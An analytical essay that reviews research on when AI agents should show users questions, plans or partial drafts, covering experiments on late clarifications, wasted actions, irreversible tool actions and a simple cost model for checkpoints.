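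Of the five reasons, execution errors have the strongest support, because the log contains both the user's instruction and the complaint that the agent didn't follow it. Misreadings and unstated requirements are also common, but telling them apart requires the project's files. Changed requirements appear in only 4.6–8.0% of sessions and 6 of 491 outcomes, but the methods behind these counts miss many smaller changes. The logs contain believable cases of unformed requirements, such as the developer's hint, but provide no count of them.

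So the first premise of the argument for checkpoints is only partly established. Users of coding agents leave out things they want often enough to cause about one complaint in eight, but it is still unclear whether they also discover new requirements often. A tool like Entire could help answer this by asking users, whenever they type a correction, whether they already knew they wanted the change when they wrote the original request. Their answers would sometimes be wrong, but users would give them before they had time to forget.

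## How much work a misread goal wastes

Checkpoints that rarely lead users to correct an agent's goal could still be worthwhile if each correction prevented a large loss. Premise 3 of the argument is that work done before the correction is partly lost. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which agents received a missing fact at different points in a run. A late correction was nearly worthless on one set of tasks but still valuable on another.

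### What counts as wasted work

Work towards a misread goal is wasted if the agent can't reuse it after a correction, as with the sales report's totals for the wrong quarters.

This definition is narrower than the one in lean manufacturing, where waste is any activity that doesn't directly add value in the customer's eyes. *Impediments to flow*, a critique of how software teams adopted the lean definition, argues that developing software is creative design, not production. A designer may need to make one layout to think of the next, so the first isn't necessarily wasted the way a duplicate part in a factory would be. Sedano, Ralph and Péraire (2017), in *Software Development Waste*, identified nine kinds of waste in software projects and listed "building the wrong feature or product" separately from "rework". That roughly matches the difference between misread goals and execution errors.

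Exploration can be necessary even when it looks like waste. An agent may have to open six database tables to find the one with the sales figures, though the report uses nothing from the other five. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on a task with an ambiguous specification, three of five runs failed hidden tests when agents were told to stop early, compared with none of five under ordinary instructions. The agents that failed hadn't read a project file that contained the relevant requirements. Ten runs are very few, but they show how cutting exploration can cause an agent to misread the task.

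The harm an action does can have little to do with the effort it took. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes. The first class, which includes reading a file, changes nothing. The second, which includes creating a file, can be undone. The third can't be undone, but the agent can make up for it, for example by sending a correction after an email or paying a fee to cancel a booking. The fourth, which includes settled payments and deleted data with no backup, can't be undone or made up for. If the agent has emailed the calendar-quarter report to the board, sending it took only seconds, so counting wasted work would miss most of the damage.

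In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools by how hard their actions are to undo. They put 62.1% in the lowest of five classes, which covers tools that only read, and 21.5% in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with about half and rated most of the others as harder to undo. The percentages also don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and an agent may read hundreds of files for every email it sends. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of their tests, deleting a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added.

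### Supplying a missing fact at different times

Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks from which an earlier team had removed some of the information. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- MCP-Atlas (36 tasks), where agents answer questions by using tools such as databases and search, usually in 6 to 20 actions
- TheAgentCompany (30 tasks), which simulates office work at a software company, in 6 to 49 actions
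- SWE-Bench Pro (18 tasks), where agents repair real code, in 1 to 121 actions

Models attempted each task under seven conditions. In one, the model had the full instructions from the start. In another, the instructions left out some information and the model never got it. In the other five, a message supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run, in words like "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The models couldn't ask questions. Each model made three attempts per condition, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested on all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas, for a total of 6,048 runs.

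Each percentage is a share of the number of actions the same model usually needed with full instructions. If it usually needed 20 actions, the messages arrived at actions 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. If it needed six, the 10% and 30% messages both arrived at action 1. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks usually took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment and those tasks provide no evidence about timing.

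### The commitment model

Before running the experiment, the researchers proposed a limit on how much late information can help:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI, or "value of information", here means how much the missing information improves the agent's chance of success. VOI(0) is its value at the start, and VOI(*t*) is its value at time *t*. The commitment, *C*(*t*), is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information.

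Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it has a certain fact and 40% when it doesn't, so VOI(0) is 40 percentage points. If a quarter of its actions already depend on that fact when the message supplying it arrives, the message can add at most 40 × 0.75 = 30 points, for a success rate of at most 70%. If three-quarters of its actions already depend on the fact, the message can add at most 10 points.

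Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise quickly when the goal was missing, because the goal shapes almost everything an agent does. They expected a slower rise when the agent didn't know which data to use, since the agent could find some of that out by looking.

The limit assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions. That is true of a settled payment but not of most code, which the agent can edit. The formula also undervalues early corrections because of how *C* is defined. If the agent's first action depends on the goal, *C* is already 1 and the formula gives the information no value, even though starting again would waste only one action. So the formula fits tasks where repair is impossible better than it fits writing a report or a program.

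### Results for missing goals

The table shows the share of tasks solved when the instruction left out the goal, such as what to produce or which format to use. Each pair is one model attempting one task.

| | MCP-Atlas (18 pairs) | TheAgentCompany (65 pairs) | SWE-Bench Pro (21 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Goal supplied at 10% | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
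| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Never supplied | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message after the first action or two was almost as good as full instructions. About three-quarters of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through the run, and all of it was gone by 70%. These shares come from small counts, since the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is from 14 pairs to 9.

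One of these tasks asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of three had to discard three to five actions. When the message came at 90%, all of them had already finished in the wrong format. But converting a small JSON file to CSV is quick, so a user who noticed the problem at final review could have had it fixed with one more message. The low scores for late messages probably reflect how badly these models used a late correction more than how much of their work could not be reused.

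Late corrections worked much better on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents that received the missing information 90% of the way through a run still solved 15 of 21 tasks, far above the rate without it. Giving them the goal at the start added 37 points, and giving it at 90% added 25. For the commitment formula to hold, no more than about a third of the agents' actions could have depended on the goal by then, which doesn't fit the idea that goals shape almost everything early on. A likelier explanation is that the agents revised code they had already written.

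However, every SWE-Bench Pro task in the set that lacked a goal also lacked something else, such as the data source or a constraint. The late message therefore supplied more than the goal, and the extra information may explain part of its value.

TheAgentCompany can't explain why the other two benchmarks' results conflict. Its agents solved only a fifth of the tasks even with full instructions, so timing could have little effect, and the differences between the rows are small enough to be chance.

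### Other kinds of missing information

When agents on MCP-Atlas didn't know which data to use, they solved 46% of tasks if they found out 10% of the way through the run, 36% if they found out at 50%, 25% at 90%, and 33% if they never found out. As the researchers had predicted, the success rate fell more gradually with delay than it did when the missing information was the goal. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 100% if they got the same kind of information 10% of the way through, 75% at 90%, and 63% without it.

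On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 12% of tasks whether or not they were given the missing constraint. On SWE-Bench Pro, they solved 81% when they learned of the constraint 10% of the way through a run, 68% when they learned of it 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never did.

The evidence is weakest for background knowledge, such as when a company's financial year starts. The experiment had only five pairs of this kind from MCP-Atlas and twelve from SWE-Bench Pro. On the SWE-Bench Pro pairs, agents did better without the information (75%) than with full instructions (67%), presumably by chance. So we can learn very little from the experiment about the kind of fact that spoiled the sales manager's report.

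The published counts are also inconsistent. Thirty tasks and three models make 90 task-model pairs on TheAgentCompany, but the results for the different kinds of information cover 130. On SWE-Bench Pro, the results cover 88 pairs when only 54 are possible. Gulati and colleagues write that they assigned each pair to one kind of information, but they seem to have counted tasks twice when two pieces were missing. If so, there is less evidence than the counts suggest.

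### Is late clarification worse than none?

The results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the abstract's claim that agents do worse when they receive any type of information after the midpoint than when they never receive it. Across the three benchmarks and all types of information, there are 22 results for messages at 70% or 90%. Twelve, including all eight from SWE-Bench Pro, are above the score without the information, four are equal to it and six are below.

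Three of the six results below the baseline differ from it by a single percentage point. Another comes from five pairs on MCP-Atlas, so one pair changes the result by 20 points. The largest sample of the six is for goals on TheAgentCompany, where the score fell from 12% to 8% when the message came at 70% of the run but was 12% when it came at 90%. The strongest case for harm is the MCP-Atlas result for missing data sources, where 25% of tasks succeeded with a message at 90% and 33% succeeded without one. In the body of the paper, the researchers reject the idea that late constraints push agents below the baseline.

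Late information can still cause errors in individual runs. In one task, agents had to write a budget report and learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. They went back to rescale what they had written, and some introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting. A person who was told this halfway through might make the same mistakes.

The claim that earlier is better has more support, but not every result fits it. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores for goals were lower at 50% of the run than at 70%. In the researchers' tests, only messages about goals and constraints clearly beat having no information, and they did so only on tasks that would otherwise fail and only up to 30% of the way through the run.

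### Counting the wasted actions

Success rates don't show how much work the agents wasted, so Gulati and colleagues also counted actions. They treated an action before the message as wasted if its effects didn't appear in a run with full instructions. They reported wasted actions as a number for SWE-Bench Pro and as a share of the actions before the message for the other two.

| Message arrives at | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
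|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 38.4% | 0.0% | 0.7 actions |
| 30% | 39.7% | 9.6% | 4.3 actions |
| 50% | 49.2% | 13.7% | 5.0 actions |
| 70% | 52.6% | 17.6% | 8.3 actions |
| 90% | 52.9% | 21.7% | 10.4 actions |

Later corrections wasted more work on all three benchmarks, but on TheAgentCompany most of the work was still usable even after a very late correction. If a run there usually took 49 actions, a correction sent 90% of the way through would arrive after 44 actions, and about ten of those would be wasted. The first steps of office tasks, such as starting a browser and finding a page, are usually the same whatever the goal.

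The researchers call this measure an upper bound, since it counts useful exploration as waste. It also lacks a baseline, because nobody measured how much two runs with identical full instructions differ. The 38.4% on MCP-Atlas, after only an action or two, suggests that these ordinary differences are large. The increase from 38.4% to 52.9% is more informative than either figure alone, although random differences could also build up over a run.

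The measure is too low in other ways. It leaves out the actions an agent takes to make repairs after the message. It also gives every action the same weight, so a database query that takes a second counts as much as an hour of building a forecast.

The wasted work cost very little money. The runs cost about $4,200 in total, including some extra sessions in which agents could ask questions. That is roughly 66 cents per run, or a minute's pay for someone earning $40 an hour. At that price, a checkpoint is unlikely to be better than letting the agent finish and running it again. The results matter for checkpoints only if runs that cost hundreds of times more waste a similar share of their work, and this experiment included no such runs.

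How long a mistake goes unnoticed may matter more than how much work each action represents. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding agents after they had made a decisive error. Runs in which the agent went on to fix the wrong problem made up 24% of failed runs but 39% of all wasted execution, and the agent typically continued for another 21 steps. These errors arose in execution, not from the users' instructions. But an agent that has misread its goal has even less reason to stop, since it may never see an error message.

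### When the models asked

Three models could question a simulated user while working on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, but in most sessions they asked nothing. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43% of the way through the run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%. GPT-5.2 asked up to five questions in a session, and Claude asked at most one.

One of GPT-5.2's questions could have prevented the mistake in the sales report: "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" If the question had come halfway through a run, though, some of the tables might already have been built with the wrong data.

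The models' instructions also warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the question tool to get it. Gemini 3 Flash still asked nothing. Users who give no such warning would probably get fewer questions overall from the three models.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but for goals that conclusion combines mismatched evidence from two benchmarks. The case for asking in the first 10% of a run comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the models' questions come from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information had no reliable effect. Models that asked more often didn't succeed more often there either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, although other differences between the models could explain that.

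### Other tests of timing

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models, and related studies give mixed results. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 165 web tasks and sent them a necessary correction or addition partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14% of tasks without the message, 47% when it came at 20% of the run, and 57% when it came at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% with the early message to 42% with the late one, but that was still far higher than its rate without a message.

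Zou and colleagues concluded that large models can reuse earlier work while smaller ones get stuck in it. The evidence about smaller models is doubtful because the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical in every task category at three of the four times, which looks like a copying error. The messages were also meant to leave earlier progress intact, so delay wastes less work than it would for a manager whose totals are all wrong.

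The difference between Opus and Sonnet also raises a question about Gulati and colleagues' claim that timing effects depend mainly on the task, not the model. They base this claim on high correlations between the models' scores, but the scores would also correlate if all the models found the same tasks hard, even if timing affected none of them.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), coding agents either asked all their questions about a client's requirements before they started coding or could alternate between questions and code. One model passed 30 tasks only when it asked first and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. New answers during coding may have repeatedly disrupted the agents' earlier decisions. The results support early clarification, but the agents chose their own questions, so the two groups differed in what information they got as well as when they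 got it.

Late information might also hurt simply because it comes in a separate message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split 31 instructions into two to eight parts, and the two models tested became much less reliable with as few as two parts. Splitting can't explain most of the decline on MCP-Atlas, because the 10% message was also separate and caused almost no decline. It may explain some of the errors agents make when they combine a correction with a long history of earlier work.

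The loss also depends on how the agent responds to the correction. Zhai and colleagues had an agent plan events, arrange trips and publish reports with simulated tools. As soon as the agent did something it couldn't simply reverse, the user contradicted it, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after it had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. An agent that started over threw away 11.41 completed actions on average, while one that went back only to the first conflicting action threw away 0.78. The quality of their results was about the same, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5 respectively.

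The figure is very low partly because, by design, the correction always came immediately after the first conflicting action, so there was usually only one action to discard. But the comparison shows that starting over can waste ten times as much work as the correction requires. Neither approach matched an agent that had the right instructions from the beginning, which scored 3.79, so a corrected agent can produce a worse result even when it loses almost no work.

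The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may handle late corrections better. But newer models still miss things that users leave unsaid. *EverydayBench* (2026) divided 77 everyday tasks into components and recorded why agents lost points. Even among four of the highest-scoring agents, there were 16.5 deductions per 100 components for work that met the explicit request but missed an implicit need. For instance, one user wanted a quick check of the market before buying a cabin to rent out, and the agent never checked what else had to be true for the plan to work. Such a report isn't wasted, because the user can keep the market figures and ask for the rest.

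### What the experiment can't show about unformed requirements

Every missing fact in the experiment had been removed from the instruction before the run began, and the message put it back. The user could have supplied "CSV" as easily at the first action as at the last. The results therefore apply to unstated requirements, and only indirectly to requirements the user hasn't formed yet.

A user who hasn't yet formed a requirement may have nothing to say 10% of the way through a run, because there is nothing to react to. Suppose a run takes an hour and any correction means starting over. A correction after 6 minutes saves 54 minutes compared with one at the end, but perhaps only one user in 20 would recognise a new requirement that early, so the average saving is 2.7 minutes. After 30 minutes, three in ten might recognise one, for an average saving of 9 minutes. After 54 minutes, four in ten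 might, but each would save only 6 minutes, for an average of 2.4. With these invented numbers, the best time for a review is the middle of the run, even though any particular correction saves more time the earlier it comes.

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to recruit people who have their own work for the agent to do. Each person would write down what they wanted, and the researchers would randomly assign them to first see the agent's work 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the way through the run, or only at the end. Anyone who asked for a change would say whether they had wanted it at the start. The researchers would record how much time and money the agent spent before the person accepted the result, and how much of the earlier work remained in it.

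Running the agent twice more, each time starting with the person's final list of requirements, would fix the main weakness in the count of wasted actions. The differences between these two runs would show how much an agent's steps vary even when it has the right requirements. Only differences beyond that level would count as waste.

Two papers already offer parts of a way to measure this waste. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reveals requirements one at a time and asks the agent only for what its current code lacks, so researchers could use it to measure how much work survives each new requirement. *Beyond expert users* (2026) uses a simulated shopper whose preferences develop during a conversation. Researchers could test a measure of reuse on a similar shopper before trying it with real users. But the shopper's designers decide how its preferences develop,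 so only real users could show how early in a run people recognise what is missing.

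## When a partial draft beats a question, a plan or a finished run

To find out about her financial year, the sales manager's agent could have asked her at the start, written a plan for her to approve, shown her one table, or built the whole report and waited for her to object. Premise 4 is that the expected loss from a misread goal outweighs the effort of a review. Even if that is true, a draft review is a poor choice when a ten-second question would get the same information.

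### What each method can reveal

What a user can object to depends on what she has in front of her.

| | Questions at the start | Specification or plan | Partial draft | Finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | No | No | In the part that exists | Yes |
| Misreading | If the agent doubts its reading | If the plan spells out the choice | If the draft shows the choice | Yes |
| Unstated requirement | If the agent notices the gap | If she notices the gap or a wrong assumption | Often | Usually |
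| Unformed requirement | Rarely, unless the agent offers options | Sometimes | Often | Often, but late |
| Changed requirement | No | Only if the plan changes her mind | If the change has happened by then | If the change has happened by then |

Questions and plans can't reveal execution errors, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. But unlike questions, a detailed plan also lists the choices the agent was wrongly confident about.

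A finished run can reveal all five if the user is willing to treat it as a throwaway prototype. A partial draft can reveal problems only in the parts that exist, so what the agent builds first matters as much as how far it has got. If it spends the first fifth of the run extracting data for every quarter, it has nothing useful to show her, but if it takes one quarter all the way to a formatted table, she can judge the periods, the layout and the breakdown.

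### How well agents ask

Two benchmarks from the data company Scale AI test whether agents notice what an instruction leaves out. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed facts from complete instructions to make 285 incomplete tasks. Gulati and colleagues later used some of these in their timing experiment. On 100 tasks that involved tools such as databases and search, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could ask a simulated user who knew the missing facts. It solved all of them with full instructions, because Pu and colleagues had picked tasks it could do.

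Asking more questions didn't always lead to a larger improvement. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both gained 32 percentage points. On code repair, though, Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and solved 79% of tasks with or without the chance to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and solved 91% of tasks when it could ask, up from 69% when it couldn't.

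A line about the user's time in Sonnet's instructions changed how often it asked questions. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive. With the executive, it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, so many of the extra questions were probably not worth an executive's time.

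Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than leaving a detail out entirely. When a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color" replaced a specific detail, agents often made a confident wrong assumption instead of asking. "Quarterly" has the same problem, since it looks like a complete instruction.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 300 tasks split evenly between database queries and coding. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory instructions, and an agent had to resolve all of them to succeed.

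| | Gaps resolved, database | Gaps resolved, coding | Tasks solved, database | Tasks solved, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 23.5% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 27.0% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 36.2% | 35.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 34.6% | 39.3% | 9.4% |

With full information, the same models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the coding tasks. The drop looks so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and an agent failed a task if it missed a single gap. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, and at best it was about six in ten. Only about a quarter of the questions Opus asked on coding tasks concerned a real gap.

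These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the weakness may not last. Trinh and colleagues trained a much smaller model to ask better questions about database tasks, and it also improved on coding tasks.

Another test by Trinh and colleagues is more relevant to questions at the start of a run. Opus found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task text. The researchers had designed the gaps to come up during the work, and they ran this test on only one model. But the result makes sense, since an agent can't know that a table has seven columns of ratings until it opens the table. Exploring takes little effort and doesn't commit the agent to anything, so the best time for questions is probably after it has explored and before it builds anything.

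In both benchmarks, the simulated user had every answer ready, so the results concern unstated requirements and unclear instructions. If an agent had asked about something the user had no view on yet, the question would have counted as irrelevant or the agent would have been told to use its own judgment.

### Options for people who can't answer

A user who can't answer an open question may still be able to choose from a list. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 people who used social media feeds every day. Nine said they wanted something different but couldn't say what. All 12 then tried a prototype that showed them what their feed mostly contained and offered directions to explore, such as more travel posts or a complete surprise. They could also type a request, but in the first round everyone clicked an option. Four wanted to type in later rounds,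 once they had a direction.

Xie and Qi followed this with an experiment on 28 other people. Half used the prototype, and the other half got a chat box that asked how it could help. The median participant typed nothing in the prototype group and 73 characters in the chat box group. Seven of the 14 people with the chat box didn't open it in the first five minutes, and four of them later said they hadn't known what to say.

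Clicking also takes less effort than typing, so people may choose options even when they know what they want. The prototype both started the conversation and offered options, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A bad choice in a feed also wastes only a few seconds of scrolling.

Still, for some unformed requirements, a question that lists options can work as well as a draft. If the agent had asked "By product, by region or by salesperson?", the manager might have seen that she needed regions without the agent having to build a table. This works only if the agent thinks of regions and she can judge the idea from its name. The writer who wanted a restrained but revealing essay needed to read a paragraph, because he would have learned little from a list of adjectives.

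### Specifications and plans

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification of what the software should do before the agent writes any code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work this way, read Reddit discussions and examined 266 public projects for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026). The agents usually wrote the first draft of the specification. One developer said he read each specification asking, "is that what I want?" Developers learned from reading the drafts how the agent had understood them and what they still had to decide.

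So a document can also help people work out their requirements, at least if they are used to reading specifications. But the interviewees' ideas kept developing as they built, and some who started with a vague idea made a prototype first. They had volunteered to talk about the method, and eight of the 21 had built tools for it, so they probably like specifications more than most developers do.

The benefit of writing a specification may come more from the thinking than from the document, as Berry and Wing suspected. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a good test. One group of developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one and withhold it, and a third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, giving the agent the specification would add nothing.

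One team on Reddit found that specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the code was better. Most of the developers skip specifications for small jobs, bug fixes and one-off scripts.

Plan approval is a lighter version of the same idea, and developers give sensible reasons for it. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan when a request is vague, before the agent "does a ton of work". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers have agents help write plans to expose assumptions and missing details, and that a strong plan lets them leave the agent alone instead of watching it. But both papers report what developers believe, and *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026)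 calls the effect of plans on outcomes the most pressing open question.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test. In it, 24 people did open-ended tasks in Excel with two versions of an agent. One version started work at once. The other, called Plan Mode, asked questions and then wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user could edit. The finished workbooks did not differ notably. With Plan Mode, people spent less effort refining the result because they stated more of their requirements when answering the agent's questions. They also rated the experience higher.

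Planning therefore seems to have affected when people said what they wanted more than it affected what they ended up with. People who saw a result immediately and then refined it did just as well, which favours finishing first, at least on tasks small enough for a study session. Plan Mode saves time only if answering its questions takes less time than the refinement it replaces.

Plan Mode combined questions, a plan and a partial draft, so the study can't show which of them helped. Users could get the partial draft by running only the first few steps of the plan and looking at the spreadsheet before continuing. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft and were testing their own prototype, which has since become part of Excel.

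A plan that nobody reads is less promising. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) told coding agents to write a plan before they started. Their early code was cleaner, but the share that passed the strictest tests fell by 3.6 points on average, while the share that passed the core tests rose by 0.8. Any improvement that approval brings to an agent's understanding of the goal probably depends on a person reading the plan with some care. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) found that extra automatic checks raised the judged quality of specification-first work from 3.51 to 3.66, but both groups wrote specifications, so the result doesn't show that specifications help.

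### Partial drafts and finished runs

No study has given the same people questions, a plan, a partial draft and a finished run, and counted the requirements each one revealed. The 1984 prototyping experiment compared early prototypes with documents but didn't count requirements. DiscoverLLM's simulated users preferred examples because their designers built them that way.

Some evidence suggests that stopping a run for a new request need not spoil it, and that smaller steps may even help. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* tested 12 models on the same 61 coding tasks in three ways. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they had every requirement at the outset, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when a simulated user also reported failures.

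But the models that worked in stages also got more turns, and so more chances to notice mistakes. The requests came from a script, so nobody discovered a requirement by looking at the software. In *SWE-Clar*, by contrast, agents asked their own questions, and they did better when they asked them all before coding.

Results on the same benchmark give a reason not to rely on later revision. When a stage failed its tests, the models fully repaired it within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Of the requirements that already worked, 11.4% failed at a later check. An agent that gets a list of corrections to a finished product may fix some of them and break something else, so the user has to review the whole product again.

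### A simple cost model

The comparison can be put into a small model. The model and its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

A run costs *C* and a review costs *h*, both in minutes. The agent has the wrong goal with probability *q*. If it does, a share *s* of the work done so far is lost when somebody corrects it. A review takes place when a fraction *x* of the run is complete, and it exposes a wrong goal with probability *r*(*x*). The expected extra cost is:

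Without a checkpoint: *q* · *s* · *C*

With one checkpoint: *h* + *q* · *s* · *C* · [*r*(*x*) · *x* + 1 − *r*(*x*)]

The part in brackets covers two outcomes. If the review exposes the wrong goal, only the work up to *x* is at risk. Otherwise, the agent finishes and the whole run is at risk. Both formulas leave out the final review, which the user does anyway. They also assume that the final review always catches the mistake and that the second attempt is right.

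Suppose *C* = 100, *h* = 5, *q* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.8.

| When the user looks | Progress, *x* | Chance of exposing a wrong goal, *r* | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | – | – | 32.0 |
| Before work starts | 0 | 0.30 | 27.4 |
| At an early draft | 0.2 | 0.80 | 16.5 |
| Halfway through | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21.8 |

For the early draft, the sum is 5 + 32 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2) = 16.5. The early draft is the best option because it reveals far more than a plan does, while the agent has done only a fifth of the work. Waiting until halfway catches a few more wrong goals but puts much more work at risk.

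That result depends on the values of *r*, which nobody has measured. A five-minute review before work starts would beat the draft if it exposed more than 64% of wrong goals. If the review took only one minute, 52% would be enough. For fiscal quarters, one good question could easily do better than that, but for the regional breakdown, an open question might expose almost none. If the early draft exposed fewer than about 59% of wrong goals, waiting until halfway would be better.

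An agent can also combine the methods. Suppose it first asks questions that take one minute of the user's time and remove 30% of the wrong goals, then shows her the early draft. The total falls to about 14.1, assuming the draft still exposes 80% of the remaining wrong goals. That assumption is optimistic if the questions have already removed the easy ones.

A checkpoint is worthwhile when:

*q* · *r*(*x*) · *s* · *C* · (1 − *x*) > *h*

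This is the condition from premise 4, *p* × *L* > *c*. The chance that a review reveals a misread goal, *p*, is *q* · *r*(*x*), and the loss the review prevents, *L*, is *s* · *C* · (1 − *x*).

### When it is cheaper to finish first

If the run costs 10 instead of 100, the early draft costs 6.2 and finishing first costs 3.2, because the review alone costs more than it could save. With the other numbers unchanged, the two policies break even when *C* is about 24.

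Two of those other numbers may overstate the value of checkpoints. In logs of coding sessions, agents misread the goal after roughly 1–4% of messages. That is a minimum, and most of those runs were short, but it is far below 40%. In a run that costs 100, the early draft is worthwhile only if the goal is wrong at least 10% of the time. The share of work lost may also be smaller. Gulati and colleagues' agents wasted about a fifth of their actions on office tasks, even when the correction came very late. With *s* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4, a run must cost about 98, rather than 24, for the early draft to break even.

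People who prefer to let the agent finish are right about many tasks. For a chart, a short script or a two-page summary, the user should look at the finished result and ask for changes. Developers who skip specifications for small jobs already do this.

She can also ask for several finished versions at once. If the agent builds one report by product, another by region and a third by salesperson, she can compare whole reports instead of imagining them. Agents can work in parallel, so three versions need not take longer than one. Two extra runs at the price of those in the timing experiment would cost about two minutes' pay at $40 an hour. But if *C* = 10 in the model were all money, two extra runs would cost 20 to avoid an expected loss of 3.2, so parallel versions make sense only when *C* is mostly waiting time.

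Parallel runs can also show where an instruction leaves something unspecified. Pu and colleagues ran each incomplete task several times and found that the outcomes of some tasks varied from run to run, which suggested that agents were filling the gap in different ways. An agent could do the same with runs that use little compute and ask the user only about the differences. But if all three reports use calendar quarters, comparing them reveals nothing about the manager's financial year, and she still has to read three reports.

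### Costs outside the model

The model counts only work that the agent has to redo, so it badly underestimates the harm from irreversible actions. Suppose a run costs 10 and ends with the agent emailing the report to the board, where a wrong report would do harm worth 200. Finishing first then costs 83.2 on average. A review before the email, with an 80% chance of exposing the mistake, lowers that to about 22. When an action is irreversible, the length of the run hardly matters, but the review has to come before the action.

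A checkpoint can take much longer if the agent has to wait for the user. The five minutes in the model cover only the time she spends reviewing. If she is in a meeting and the agent sits idle for an hour, and that hour matters to her, the total for the early draft rises from 16.5 to 76.5 minutes. The agent can avoid much of this delay by working on parts that don't depend on her answer. For example, it could prepare the database query while it waits to hear about the layout.

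The user also loses time getting back to what she was doing before the review. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues on the burden of recovering from badly timed interruptions, and a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey which found that the effects of an interruption depend on its timing. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and loss of the user's trust as three drawbacks of asking, but they didn't measure them. Nobody seems to have measured them for reviews of agents' work. Until somebody does, an agent should at least ask its questions in one message and, where it can, wait for a natural break in her work.

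A review reveals less when people approve work carelessly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a user study of agents doing everyday tasks, every initial plan for the high-risk tasks had flaws, yet many participants judged the plans trustworthy. Taking part in the planning improved the plan for one task, so people can correct plans, but they often don't see the need. In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, most of the people who used specification tools read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. If carelessness cuts the chance that the early draft exposes a wrong goal from 80% to 40%, the cost rises from 16.5 to 26.8.

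A wrong table is easier to notice than a wrong sentence in a long document, which may be a reason to prefer drafts to plans. But a polished table can look right even when it's wrong. A short review with one or two specific decisions will probably get more attention than either.

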